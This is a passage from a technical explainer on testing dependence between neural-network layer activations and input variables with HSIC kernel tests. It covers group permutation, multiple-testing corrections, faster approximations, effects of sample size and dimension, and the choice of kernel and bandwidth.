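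The remedy is to shuffle whole groups. In this example, an image and its copy keep the same value of V, and the researcher exchanges values only between images. This restores the six arrangements and the p-value of 1/3. The details depend on the data:

- If V has one value per group, such as the sentiment of a text, the researcher shuffles these values between texts, and all tokens of a text receive the same new value.
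- If V changes within a group, such as an object's height from frame to frame, the researcher gives the entire sequence of heights from one video to another. This requires videos with equal numbers of frames.
- If there are many groups, the researcher can keep a single token, frame or copy from each and shuffle as usual.

Shuffling whole groups assumes that the groups are exchangeable, which can fail if several videos come from the same camera. The number of groups also sets a minimum p-value. Four videos of 1,000 frames each give 4,000 rows but only 24 ways to shuffle the videos, so p cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.042.

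A single long video has no groups to exchange. Gretton and colleagues mention an earlier study of signals that kept only samples separated by a long enough delay. Zhang and colleagues cite results that extend the theory to observations whose dependence on each other weakens as the time between them grows. Shuffling only among pictures with the same class label tests instead for dependence beyond what the label explains.

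### Many tests at once

A researcher who examines 32 layers and 20 input variables runs 640 tests. If every layer is independent of every variable, each test still rejects with probability 0.05, so the researcher can expect about 32 false alarms. This average is the same whether or not the tests are related. But neighbouring layers have similar representations and are usually tested on the same pictures, so false alarms tend to occur in several adjacent layers at once. If a variable appears to affect layers 11 to 15, all five rejections may come from one coincidence in the sample.

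The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 640 tests rejects only if its p-value is at most 0.05/640, or about 0.000078. The probability of even one false rejection is then at most 0.05. Since a permutation p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), each test needs at least 12,799 shuffles, and the whole study needs about 8.2 million. With 12,799 shuffles, a test rejects only if every shuffled value is below the observed one. Pfister and colleagues add that the correction is often conservative, meaning that it rejects less often than its level allows.

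The uncorrected formula b / B is particularly harmful here because a p-value of zero passes any threshold. With 200 shuffles, an independent pair has about a 1/201 chance of producing a p-value of zero, so on average about three of 640 independent pairs would pass the Bonferroni-corrected threshold.

The gamma approximation avoids the shuffles, but it can be poor far out in the tail, where the Bonferroni threshold lies. Suppose the null distribution has one weight of 1 and ten weights of 0.1. The probability that n · HSIC_b exceeds 16 is then about 0.00011, which is too large to reject independence. The gamma distribution with the same mean and variance gives about 0.000005, so the gamma test would reject it.

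Testing the layers together reduces the number of shuffles needed to a few hundred. For one variable, the researcher applies each shuffle to all 32 layers, puts their HSIC values on a common scale, and records the largest. A layer counts as dependent if its observed value, on the same scale, exceeds 95% of these maxima. This limits the chance of any false rejection among the 32 layers and takes their similarity into account. The researcher must still correct for testing 20 variables.

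False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, so a few errors are acceptable if there are many correct findings. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the 640 p-values in increasing order and finds the largest rank k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 · k / 640. It then rejects independence for the k smallest p-values. If 100 pairs have very small p-values, the threshold at rank 100 is about 0.0078, and 127 shuffles can produce a p-value that small. If only one pair is dependent, its p-value usually has to meet the rank-1 threshold, which is the same as Bonferroni's. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain technical sense.

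Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to a learned representation in *Conditional variational autoencoders for cosmological model discrimination and anomaly detection*. Their network compresses simulated spectra of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, into five numbers. They test each number against each cosmological parameter with HSIC, compute permutation p-values with the added 1, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across all pairs. They use normalised HSIC separately to describe the strength of each dependence.

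Which correction to use depends on the claim. False-discovery control suits a map of which layers depend on which variables, because a few wrong entries are acceptable. If the researcher picked one layer from 640 results and claims that it depends on a variable, that claim needs the stricter protection.

### Cost and faster tests

A Gram matrix for n pictures contains n² kernel values. That is 250,000 values for 500 pictures, but 2.5 billion for 50,000 pictures, which take up about 20 gigabytes in double precision. Shuffling only rearranges the rows and columns of L, so it doesn't require new kernel values, but each shuffle still takes about n² multiplications.

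Zhang and colleagues compare three ways to avoid the full matrices:

- Random Fourier features use the fact that the Gaussian kernel is an average of cosines, cos(w · (z − z′)), over random vectors w. Drawing a few hundred of these vectors gives each picture a short list of features, and HSIC becomes the sum of squared covariances between the two lists. This works only for kernels that depend on the difference between two observations.
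- The Nyström method describes each picture by its similarity to a small set of reference pictures and works with any kernel.
- The block method divides the pictures into small blocks, computes the unbiased HSIC in each, and averages the results. The average is approximately normal when there are many blocks, so the threshold is easy to find.

Storing 200 features for each of 50,000 pictures takes 10 million numbers per variable, instead of 2.5 billion for the full kernel matrix. Zhang and colleagues tested the approximations on a weak non-linear dependence, using 200 random features, 200 reference points or blocks of 200. Random features gave the highest power for a given number of samples, followed by the Nyström method and then the block method. In a smaller experiment with 10 features or reference points, the approximations detected the dependence less often than full HSIC. A fixed, finite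 list of features cannot distinguish every pair of distributions, so the approximate kernel is not characteristic even if the original is.

Laumann, Liu and Barahona (2026), in *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test*, keep the full Gram matrices but replace the shuffles with a normal quantile. Their method, published in May 2026, goes through the pictures in order. For picture i, it multiplies the matching entries of the centred K and the centred L for every earlier picture j, adds up the products and divides by i:

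uᵢ = (1/i) · Σ_{j<i} (HKH)ᵢⱼ (HLH)ᵢⱼ

The test statistic is Σuᵢ / √(Σuᵢ²). Under independence, the expected value of each uᵢ given the earlier pictures is close to zero. Terms whose expected value given the past is exactly zero form a martingale difference sequence, and for such a sequence this statistic is approximately standard normal. The test therefore rejects independence at level 0.05 if the statistic exceeds 1.645, whatever the distributions of Z and V.

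On a graphics processor, with ten-dimensional variables, this was 24 to 60 times faster than HSIC with 200 shuffles, and the advantage was greatest for the largest samples. With 500 observations, a test took 0.0011 seconds, compared with 0.028 seconds for the permutation test. If the permutation test's time grows in proportion to the number of shuffles, the 640 Bonferroni tests on 500 pictures would take about 19 minutes, which is still practical.

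The martingale test can also reject far too often. With one-dimensional variables, its false rejection rate stayed between 0.015 and 0.060 for samples of 10 to 16,000. With 500 dimensions, the rate was 0.36 for 500 observations and fell to 0.07 only at 16,000. Laumann and colleagues suggest keeping the dimension below about n^0.875, which is about 230 for 500 pictures. A layer with 512 units would need about 1,250 pictures. Both variables had the same high dimension in their experiments, so the error may be different for a layer paired with a single height. Where the false rejection rate was close to 0.05, the test had almost the same power as the permutation test. Laumann and colleagues estimated each rate from at most 1,000 simulated datasets, which is too few to check the normal approximation at the Bonferroni level of 0.000078.

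*Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (Duda, Bracha and Przybysz, 2025) proposes an alternative that avoids kernels. The method replaces each coordinate by its rank, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies polynomials of one coordinate of Z by polynomials of one coordinate of V and averages the products over the sample. Under independence, each average is close to zero, and after multiplication by √n it is approximately standard normal. The test examines the largest and smallest of these values. Apart from the initial sorting, each average takes time proportional to n. The trace in HSIC needs n² multiplications of matching entries. The paper gives n² for HSIC in one place, but in another it gives about n^2.37, the time needed to multiply two n by n matrices.

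Testing a layer of 512 units against one object height with polynomials up to degree 4 requires 512 × 16 = 8,192 averages. If both variables have d dimensions, the number grows with d². Duda and colleagues report that, with 1,000 samples, one version of their test detected a slight rotation of two independent two-dimensional variables earlier than HSIC with the gamma approximation did. They describe the paper as an initial version and plan more extensive benchmarks. The basic test uses only one unit at a time, so it would miss the two units that determine V only in combination. Including pairs of units would detect them, but the layer has 130,816 pairs.

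## How do sample size and dimension affect the result?

For the same layer and input variable, the HSIC value can differ greatly between a sample of 50 pictures and one of 5,000, and the test can give opposite results. Layer width also matters, because random variation in thousands of units can hide a dependence that involves only a few of them.

### The offset under independence

The self-pairs that bias HSIC_b upwards give it a positive average even when the variables are independent. Let s and t again be the average similarities between two different pictures, in activations and in object height. For Gaussian kernels, or any others with a self-similarity of 1, the exact average and its approximation are:

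E[HSIC_b] = (n − 1)/n² · (1 − s)(1 − t) ≈ (1 − s)(1 − t)/n

In the four-input example, the two average similarities between different inputs are 0.738 and 0.333. The formula gives 3/16 × (1 − 0.738) × (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.033, which matches the average over random assignments.

Suppose that object heights are uniform between 0 and 1 and that the median heuristic sets both bandwidths. Then t is about 0.56. For a wide layer of independent units, s is about 0.61, for reasons explained below. The formula gives these averages:

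| Pictures | Average HSIC_b under independence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0034 |
| 100 | 0.0017 |
| 500 | 0.00034 |
| 5,000 | 0.000034 |

An HSIC of 0.004 is about 12 times the average for independent data when computed from 500 pictures, but barely above that average when computed from 50.

The biased estimator of HSIC averages above zero even when the variables are independent, and this offset shrinks as the sample grows, so values from different sample sizes are not comparable. Suppose one layer is measured on 100 pictures and another on 1,000. If the first layer is independent of object height, its estimate averages 0.0017. If the second has a true HSIC of 0.001, its estimate averages about 0.0012, so the independent layer appears more dependent. The unbiased estimator removes the offset, but its chance variation still shrinks as the sample grows. A value of 0.001 may therefore be within chance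 variation with 50 pictures but very strong evidence of dependence with 5,000.

### Power and sample size

If the variables are independent, both the typical estimate and the rejection threshold shrink in proportion to 1/n. If they are dependent, the estimate settles around the true HSIC, with an approximately normal error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Zhang and colleagues explain. As n grows, the threshold eventually falls below any positive HSIC.

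The case of one unit with linear kernels shows how quickly this happens. There the test rejects when the squared sample correlation between activation and height exceeds 3.84/n, and its power is approximately:

| True correlation | 50 pictures | 500 pictures | 5,000 pictures | 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.61 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |
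| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

The test's power depends on the number of pictures times the squared correlation, so detecting a correlation one-tenth as strong with the same power takes 100 times as many pictures. With 50 pictures, the test misses a moderate correlation of 0.3 almost half the time. With a million pictures, it would almost always reject independence even if the correlation were only 0.01. At that correlation, height accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variance in the activation, which is negligible for most purposes.

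This matters for natural photographs, where an object's position is statistically related to its type, its size and the background. Few properties of such photographs are likely to be exactly independent of a layer's activations, so with a large enough sample the test will reject independence for almost any property a researcher tries.

### Distances between wide representations

In a layer with 4,096 units whose activations are independent standard normal variables, the squared distance between two representations is a sum of 4,096 independent terms, one per unit. Its mean is 8,192 and its standard deviation is 181, or about 2.2% of the mean. Distances vary so little because unusually large and small terms mostly cancel. As a result, the representations of nearly all pairs of pictures are almost equally far apart, an effect called distance concentration.

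The median heuristic sets σ² to about 8,192 in this case. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), the similarity between two different pictures is then close to exp(−½) ≈ 0.607, and about two-thirds of pairs have a similarity between 0.600 and 0.613. Only the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, which compare each picture with itself, differ much from this value, because they equal 1.

Over such a narrow range, the exponential curve is practically a straight line, so the kernel is almost a linear function of the squared distance:

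‖z − z′‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2 z·z′

Centring removes the first two terms because each involves only one picture, which leaves a term proportional to the linear kernel, z·z′. The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic, so HSIC is zero only under independence. But the part of HSIC that comes from non-linear functions of the activations is now too small to distinguish from noise with a realistic sample size.

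### Falling power

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, dispute the common belief that these tests work well in high dimension. They trace the belief partly to error bounds that do not contain the dimension, such as the one from Song and colleagues. Such a bound limits the error of the estimate but doesn't guarantee power, because the true value may shrink towards zero as the dimension grows.

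Simulations can also understate how much power falls as the dimension increases. Suppose two groups of observations differ by 1 in the mean of a single coordinate. If a simulation adds coordinates whose means also differ by 1, each new coordinate makes the groups easier to tell apart, and power may hardly fall. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the amount of information constant as the dimension increases, which for tests of independence means keeping the mutual information constant.

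Most of their calculations concern the maximum mean discrepancy between two groups, which determines HSIC for a yes-or-no property. For two groups of Gaussian vectors with unit variances whose means differ by 1 in one coordinate, a Gaussian kernel without the 2 and with a bandwidth of √d gives:

MMD² ≈ 1 / ((d + 2)e)

The squared discrepancy is about 0.0036 with 100 coordinates and about 0.00009 with 4,096. If half of the pictures have the property, HSIC is one-eighth of these values. Chance variation in HSIC also falls as the number of coordinates, d, grows, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√d, so the dependence becomes harder to detect.

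In their simulations of this case, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, and the median heuristic gave the highest power. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, much larger bandwidths gave higher power, though it still fell with dimension. They also tested independence with distance correlation, the normalised form of distance covariance, on Gaussian vectors with a fixed number of correlated coordinates (4 or 8 non-zero entries off the diagonal of the covariance matrix). Power again fell with dimension, and removing the bias from the statistic did not help.

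A similar calculation gives concrete sample sizes for the classifier. Suppose that one unit has a correlation of 0.3 with object height and that all other units are independent noise with the same variance. With linear kernels, the test adds up the squared covariances of all the units, so every irrelevant unit adds noise to the total:

| Units in the layer | Power with 500 pictures | Pictures needed for 80% power |
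|---|---|---|
| 1 | > 0.99 | about 90 |
| 512 | 0.39 | about 950 |
| 4,096 | 0.13 | about 2,600 |

The required sample grows roughly with the square root of the number of units. Nothing about the informative unit changes from row to row.

### Which dependence survives

*Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proves that when both variables are vectors whose dimensions grow much faster than the sample size, the unbiased HSIC estimate with median bandwidths is approximately a constant times a sum of squared sample covariances. The sum runs over all pairs of coordinates, one from each vector. The test can still detect linear dependence between coordinates, but its power against purely non-linear dependence falls towards its significance level.

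They illustrated this with a vector of independent standard normal coordinates and a second vector containing their squares. Each coordinate determines its partner completely, but the two are uncorrelated. At level 0.05, the permutation test with a Gaussian kernel had the following power, based on 5,000 simulated datasets:

| Observations | 5 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.098 |
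| 30 | 0.741 | 0.192 |
| 60 | 0.998 | 0.361 |

Power falls as the number of coordinates grows, even though each added coordinate brings another fully dependent pair. With a Laplacian kernel, power was 0.779 for 60 observations of 30 coordinates. Linear dependence was much easier to detect. When each coordinate of the second vector was an equal mixture of noise and the matching coordinate of the first vector, the test with a Gaussian kernel had a power of 0.935 for 10 observations of 30 coordinates.

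As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues compute HSIC separately for every pair of coordinates and add up the results. In the experiment with squares, this test detected the dependence in every dataset with 30 or 60 observations. Its power was lower for the linear mixture, at 0.648. It would also miss the two units that determine a property only in combination. *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2019) gives a simulated example in which adding up results from separate coordinates loses power for a similar reason.

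Gao and colleagues also show that a test based on distance correlation can still detect one class of purely non-linear dependence, with power approaching 1, if both dimensions grow more slowly than √n. The result of Zhu and colleagues, that the test detects only linear dependence, applies when both dimensions grow faster than n². Both results describe limits and give no exact cut-offs. Taken literally, for 512 dimensions the first would require far more than 262,144 observations and the second far fewer than 23. A typical study with 500 or 5,000 pictures lies between the two, where Gao and colleagues describe the test's behaviour as largely unknown.

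Object height is a single number, so distances between heights do not concentrate, and the result of Zhu and colleagues doesn't apply directly. If the kernel on a wide layer is effectively linear but the kernel on height is still characteristic, HSIC can detect any dependence of a unit's average activation on height, including a curved one. In principle, it can therefore still detect the unit with activation (V − ½)². The test would have trouble detecting dependence in a unit whose activations become more variable towards the top of the picture while their average stays the same.

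We should still expect a small HSIC when only one variable has many dimensions. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation* (2017) describes a similar result for standard normal vectors. If one vector's dimension stays fixed while the other's grows, their true distance correlation approaches zero, whatever the dependence between them.

### How many directions real activations use

All these examples with independent coordinates are pessimistic for networks, because the units of a layer are usually correlated and much of their variance often lies in a few directions. Concentration depends on the number of directions that carry the variance, and the number of units is only an upper limit. For Gaussian activations, a formula from Zhu and colleagues implies that the standard deviation of the squared distance, relative to its mean, is √(2/m), where:

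m = (sum of the variances along all principal directions)² / (sum of their squares)

For 4,096 independent units with equal variances, m is 4,096. If ten directions instead share 90% of the variance equally and the other 4,086 share the rest, m is about 12, and squared distances vary by about 40% instead of 2%. The kernel values then spread out, and the kernel is no longer close to linear. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with squares using a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring coordinates, power for 60 observations of 30 coordinates rose from 0.361 to 0.918.

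*High-Dimensional Independence Testing via Maximum and Average Distance Correlations* (2020) shows that distance correlation tends to zero as the dimension grows if the share of dependent coordinate pairs also tends to zero and every coordinate keeps some variance. If the variance of the irrelevant coordinates tends to zero instead, the problem is equivalent to a low-dimensional one.

Low effective dimension helps only if the dependence lies in high-variance directions. If a layer represents object height along a direction with 0.1% of the variance, that direction contributes on average only 0.1% of each squared distance, and the test may miss it even if the effective dimension m is 12. Researchers can compute the spread of squared distances for any layer before testing. A spread of 2% indicates that the Gaussian kernel is nearly linear, but a spread of 40% does not show that the kernel responds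 to the relevant direction.

### Reducing the dimension first

Researchers often reduce the representation's dimension before testing, for example by keeping only its first ten principal components. The test then measures dependence between those ten components and object height. If they depend on height, the full layer does too, because they are a function of its activations. If the test detects no dependence, the layer may still depend on height through the discarded components, because principal component analysis ranks components by variance, without using height.

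Another way to shorten a representation is to average over the picture. A convolutional layer may have 512 channels, each with a 7 by 7 grid of activations for different parts of the picture, which makes 25,088 activations. Averaging each channel over its grid leaves 512 numbers but discards where in the grid each channel was active, which may be the main way the layer represents position. A researcher could easily fail to detect position in the averages even when it is obvious in the full grid.

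The permutation test remains valid if the reduction uses only the activations, because shuffling the heights does not change the reduction. Choosing the 20 units most correlated with height on the pictures used for the test would invalidate it, since some units correlate with height by chance. The researcher would need to choose the units on separate pictures or repeat the choice after every shuffle.

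### Planning a sample

No general formula gives the power for a real layer, but a researcher can measure it by planting a dependence of known strength. Reddi and colleagues describe the usual procedure for simulations, which is to draw many samples from a distribution with a known dependence and count the rejections. With real activations, it can work as follows:

1. Record the activations and object heights for a large pool of pictures, say 20,000.
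2. Choose a direction in activation space, compute each picture's position along it, and standardise these positions to mean 0 and variance 1. Call them aᵢ.
3. Give each picture the score ρaᵢ + √(1 − ρ²)εᵢ, where εᵢ is fresh standard normal noise and ρ is the strength of the planted dependence.
4. Reassign the real heights in order of the scores, so that the picture with the lowest score receives the lowest height, and so on.
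5. Draw n pictures at random and run the planned test, with the same kernels, bandwidth rule, number of shuffles and correction for multiple tests.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 500 times. The share of rejections estimates the power for that n and ρ.

This changes only the pairing of heights and pictures, so both sets of values stay realistic. It also removes any real dependence except what results from the planted one. With ρ = 0 the pairing is random, and the test should reject about 5% of the time at level 0.05, which provides a check on the code. With 500 repetitions and a true power of 0.8, the estimated power has a standard error of about 0.02.

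The direction of the planted dependence can affect the result as much as the sample size. The first principal component gives an optimistic estimate of power, so it is worth repeating the procedure with the hundredth component or a random direction. Using the standardised square of aᵢ in step 3 plants a non-linear dependence. If power is high for aᵢ but low for its square, the kernel is probably acting almost linearly on that layer.

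Before the real test, the researcher chooses the weakest dependence worth detecting and finds the sample size n at which the power to detect it reaches, say, 0.8. If that takes 3,000 pictures and only 500 are available, the test could easily miss a dependence that weak.

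## How does the choice of kernel affect the result?

With characteristic kernels, HSIC is positive whenever the variables are dependent, so the test will eventually detect any dependence as the sample grows. But changing only the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel can change the sample size the test needs by a factor of thousands.

### Very small and very large bandwidths

Take the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²)) on a layer's activations. As σ approaches zero, the similarity between any two different representations falls to 0, while each representation still has a similarity of 1 to itself. The Gram matrix K becomes the identity matrix, and since H times H is H, the statistic simplifies:

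trace(KHLH) = trace(HL) = (sum of the diagonal of L) − (sum of all entries of L)/n

Shuffling the object heights rearranges L but changes neither sum, so every shuffled value of HSIC_b equals the observed one. The p-value is therefore 1, and the test has no power. For 500 pictures with uniformly distributed heights and a median bandwidth on height, HSIC_b is about 0.00088 for every ordering of the heights, however strongly the layer depends on height.

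It is easy to choose too small a bandwidth by accident. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Independence Testing*, warn that a casual user might always choose a bandwidth of 1. For 512 independent units with variance 1, the squared distance between two representations is about 1,024. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 then gives them a similarity of about exp(−512), or 10^−222, which a computer stores as zero in single precision.

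If σ is very large, every exponent is close to zero, where the exponential curve is almost straight. Centring then leaves only the linear kernel, as it does when the distances in a wide layer are nearly equal. Here the kernel is divided by σ², which scales the observed and shuffled values equally and so doesn't affect the p-value. If both bandwidths are very large, the test can detect only linear dependence.

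### Linear and Gaussian kernels on a small example

Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². X determines Y, but their covariance is E[X³] − E[X]·E[X²] = 0, so HSIC with linear kernels is zero.

With Gaussian kernels of bandwidth 1, values that differ by 1 have similarity 0.607, and values that differ by 2 have similarity 0.135. Averaging over the nine equally likely pairs gives the three terms of HSIC:

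HSIC(X, Y) = 0.5269 + 0.5223 − 1.0354 ≈ 0.014

When Y = X², only the kernel on X needs to be non-linear for HSIC to detect the dependence. With a Gaussian kernel on X and a linear one on Y, HSIC is about 0.018, because some functions built from the Gaussian kernel's features correlate with X². If the kernels are swapped, HSIC is zero, because X is uncorrelated with every function of X².

Changing both bandwidths together gives the following values. The last column shows HSIC divided by the average of HSIC_b for 100 observations under independence, which makes the rows comparable.

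| Bandwidth | HSIC | HSIC relative to its average under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.148 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.00044 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.00000004 | 0.25 |

At large bandwidths, the number of observations needed to detect this dependence grows roughly with the square of the bandwidth. The smallest bandwidth works best here only because X has three values, so many observations are exactly equal and the Gram matrix approaches the same-or-different kernel as the bandwidth shrinks. Activations that vary continuously almost never repeat, so with a tiny bandwidth their Gram matrix would approach the identity matrix and the test would fail.

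### The median heuristic

The median heuristic avoids both extremes by giving a typical pair of observations a similarity of exp(−½), or about 0.607. It needs no tuning and adapts to the units of measurement, because multiplying every activation by ten also multiplies the bandwidth by ten. However, the median distance has no special connection to the dependence that a researcher wants to detect. Albert, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures*, say that such choices are heuristic and have no theoretical guarantees, and note that some researchers use the mean distance instead.

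The heuristic fails when the dependence is on a much finer scale than the typical distance. Suppose a unit's activation is cos(20πV), which rises and falls ten times between the bottom and the top of the picture. For uniform heights, the median distance is 0.29, but the pattern repeats every 0.1. With a linear kernel on the activation and a bandwidth of 0.29 on height, the true HSIC is so small that the average of HSIC_b under independence doesn't fall to that value until there are about 140,000 pictures. With a bandwidth of 0.02, this takes about 43 pictures.

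Albert and colleagues measured the test's power across a grid of bandwidths, using noisy points on two concentric circles, with X and Y as the horizontal and vertical coordinates. With 200 observations, power was close to 1 when each bandwidth was about a quarter of the variable's standard deviation. Power fell gradually as the bandwidths moved away from these values, and vanished when they were very large or very small. For normally distributed data, the median distance between observations is about 0.95 standard deviations, nearly four times the best bandwidth in this experiment.

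The Gaussian kernel blurs the difference between the joint density and the product of the marginals, and HSIC measures what remains. A wide kernel averages away fine patterns, while a narrow one makes the estimate noisy because few pairs of observations have noticeable similarity. For X and Y with p and q coordinates, Albert and colleagues derive an optimal bandwidth proportional to n^(−2/(4δ + p + q)), where δ describes the smoothness of the dependence. If X and Y are single numbers and δ = 2, ten times as many observations reduce this bandwidth by 37%. A bandwidth set to the median distance stays about the same, so it doesn't use the finer detail that a larger sample can reveal. In practice δ is unknown, so the optimal bandwidth can't be calculated directly.

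A different problem arises in a late layer of a classifier, where pictures of the same class often have similar activations and so form clusters. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of pairs come from different classes, so the median distance is typical of those pairs. If distances within a class are a tenth of the median, two pictures of the same class have a similarity of about 0.995. The test can still detect differences between classes, but it is barely sensitive to how activations change with object height within a class.

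The bandwidth is also unstable when the two clusters are nearly equal in size. Among 500 pictures, the median distance is between pictures in different clusters if the clusters contain 261 and 239 pictures, but between pictures in the same cluster if they contain 262 and 238. Moving a single picture from one cluster to the other can therefore change the bandwidth tenfold.

### Coordinates with very large values

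A Gaussian kernel uses only the total distance between two representations, and a few units can dominate that total. Suppose 511 units have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100. The large unit contributes 95% of the average squared distance, and each of the others about 0.01%, so a test of the whole layer effectively tests that one unit. Activations like this are common in transformer language models.

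Standardising divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation, so that all 512 units contribute equally. This scaling is equivalent to giving each unit its own bandwidth, and Albert and colleagues define their kernels with a separate bandwidth for every coordinate. Standardising usually also subtracts the mean, which has no effect here because it doesn't change any distance.

With linear kernels, a unit with a large variance can greatly raise or lower power. In the earlier example, only one of 512 units was correlated with object height, and power with 500 pictures was 0.39. All units had the same variance, as they do after standardising. If one unit instead has a standard deviation of 100, power falls to about 0.05 if that unit is noise, but rises above 0.99 if it is the one that depends on height.

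Standardising helps when a unit's scale is unrelated to its relevance. It can also magnify noise, because a unit that hardly varies gets the same weight as every other unit. A unit that never varies has a standard deviation of zero and has to be dropped.

Some units have very large activations for only a few inputs. If a unit has an activation of about 1,000 in 1% of pictures and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 1, its overall standard deviation is about 100. Dividing the activations by this shrinks the standard deviation among the other 99% of pictures to about 0.01. Replacing the activations with their ranks avoids this.

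### Kernels for the input variable

The kernel on the input variable determines which values of that variable count as similar. A Gaussian kernel suits object height, because nearby heights describe nearly the same position.

For categories, researchers usually use one-hot codes, which are lists with a 1 for the correct category and 0 everywhere else. A linear kernel on these codes is the same-or-different kernel. A Gaussian kernel on them gives the same permutation test as the linear kernel at any bandwidth, because all pairs of different categories are equally far apart. If we numbered the 80 object types in MS COCO from 1 to 80 and used a Gaussian kernel on the numbers, types 3 and 4 would count as similar only because they are next to each other in the list. The test would still have the correct level, but its power would depend on an arbitrary numbering.

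Angles need a cyclic kernel. Rotations of 1° and 359° are almost the same, but as plain numbers they are 358 apart. Replacing each angle θ by the point (cos θ, sin θ) solves this, and a Gaussian kernel on these points becomes:

l(θ, θ′) = exp(−(1 − cos(θ − θ′)) / σ²)

A linear kernel on the points (cos θ, sin θ) equals cos(θ − θ′). If the angles are uniformly distributed, HSIC with this kernel cannot detect that a unit with activation cos 2θ depends on θ. Such a unit responds equally to an object and to the same object turned by 180°. A line or an edge looks the same after half a turn, so its angle should be doubled before it is converted to a point on the circle.

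Counts have an order, but equal differences may not be equally important. The difference between no people and one person usually matters more than the difference between 20 and 21. Transforming the counts with log(1 + count) makes the first difference about 15 times the second. The median heuristic can fail on counts. If 75% of pictures contain no people, more than half of all pairs have a distance of zero, so the median heuristic gives a bandwidth of zero and the Gaussian kernel is undefined.

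An ordinal kernel takes the smaller of the two counts, as the distance kernel did for heights, so it needs no bandwidth. This equals a linear kernel on yes-or-no features such as "at least one person" and "at least two people". Counts of 3 and 5 share three of these features, while counts of 0 and 5 share none. The same coding works for ratings from 1 to 5. One-hot codes ignore the order, which makes a gradual trend harder to detect but can help if a layer responds only to pictures with exactly two people.

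### Trying several kernels

If a researcher tries several kernels and reports the first that rejects independence, the probability of a false rejection can exceed the test's stated level. With five independent tests at level 0.05, the probability of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. Tests of the same pictures with different kernels are usually related, so the true rate may be lower, but it can be as high as 0.25. Trying different ways to standardise or shorten the representation causes the same problem.

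The simplest solution is to choose the kernel before looking at any results. A researcher can also choose it using separate pictures, but this leaves fewer for the test. With a Bonferroni correction, each of the five tests would use a significance level of 0.01, which is unnecessarily strict if their results are closely related.

An aggregated test uses many bandwidths and takes the relation between them into account. The procedure of Albert and colleagues gives each pair of bandwidths a share of the level, with shares that add up to at most 1, and then works as follows:

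1. Shuffle the pairing B₁ times and compute HSIC for every pair of bandwidths after each shuffle. These values give a threshold for each bandwidth pair at any chosen level.
2. Choose a number u and test each bandwidth pair at level u times its share. Using a second set of B₂ shuffles, count how often at least one pair rejects.
3. Adjust u until this happens in 5% of the second set of shuffles.
4. Reject independence if the observed HSIC exceeds the adjusted threshold for at least one bandwidth pair.

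If all bandwidths give nearly the same result, u can be much larger than 0.05. The second set of shuffles estimates u, and Albert and colleagues prove that its exact value is never below 0.05, so the procedure is at least as powerful as a Bonferroni correction with the same shares. It is also no more likely to miss a dependence than a test that uses only the best bandwidth pair, at a level of 0.05 times that pair's share. In their theory, not knowing the best bandwidth has roughly the same effect as dividing the sample size n by log log n, which is about 1.8 for 500 pictures and 2.1 for 5,000, though the result leaves other constants unspecified.

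Experiments compared the aggregated test with six others on 1,000 simulated datasets of 200 observations for each setting. The bandwidths started at each variable's standard deviation and were halved six times. The data included wave patterns, noisy circles, a variable whose spread depended on the other variable, and correlated Gaussian variables. The aggregated test was competitive in all cases and usually had higher power than a single HSIC test. Distance covariance performed very well on the Gaussian data but poorly on the others. Each variable had only one or two coordinates, so these results are weak evidence of how the tests would perform on a layer with 512 units.

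Adding bandwidths can reduce power. With equal shares, power on the noisy circles rose until there were three or four bandwidths per variable, then fell. With shares that decreased for smaller bandwidths, power rose and then levelled off. Albert and colleagues recommend decreasing shares with five or six bandwidths per variable, which gives 25 or 36 pairs. The smallest shares require thresholds far out in the tail, so the test needs many shuffles. Albert and colleagues used 3,000 shuffles in the first set and 500 in the second.

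In *Efficient Aggregated Kernel Tests using Incomplete U-statistics*, Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2022) reduce the computation needed by comparing only some pairs of observations. Shuffling would require kernel values for other pairs, so they multiply the terms of the statistic by random signs instead. They prove that the false positive rate stays within the chosen level at any sample size. They tried the test with 25 bandwidth pairs on uniform data with small, regular bumps in the joint density, using up to 1,000 observations and a total of two to five dimensions. Comparing each observation with up to 200 others gave almost the same power as using all pairs. Comparing it with only one other was much faster but gave low power.

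Aggregating bandwidths cannot help if no Gaussian kernel suits the data. Xu and colleagues showed this with a mixture of two Gaussian distributions in which one coordinate of X and one coordinate of Y were dependent but uncorrelated, and the rest were noise. With a reasonably large sample, a test using the median heuristic detected the dependence reliably in 4 dimensions, but not in 10 or 15. Tuning the bandwidth for power or aggregating over bandwidths helped little, but a test using a kernel learned by a neural network needed far fewer observations.

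## Can a learned kernel or a trained probe detect more?

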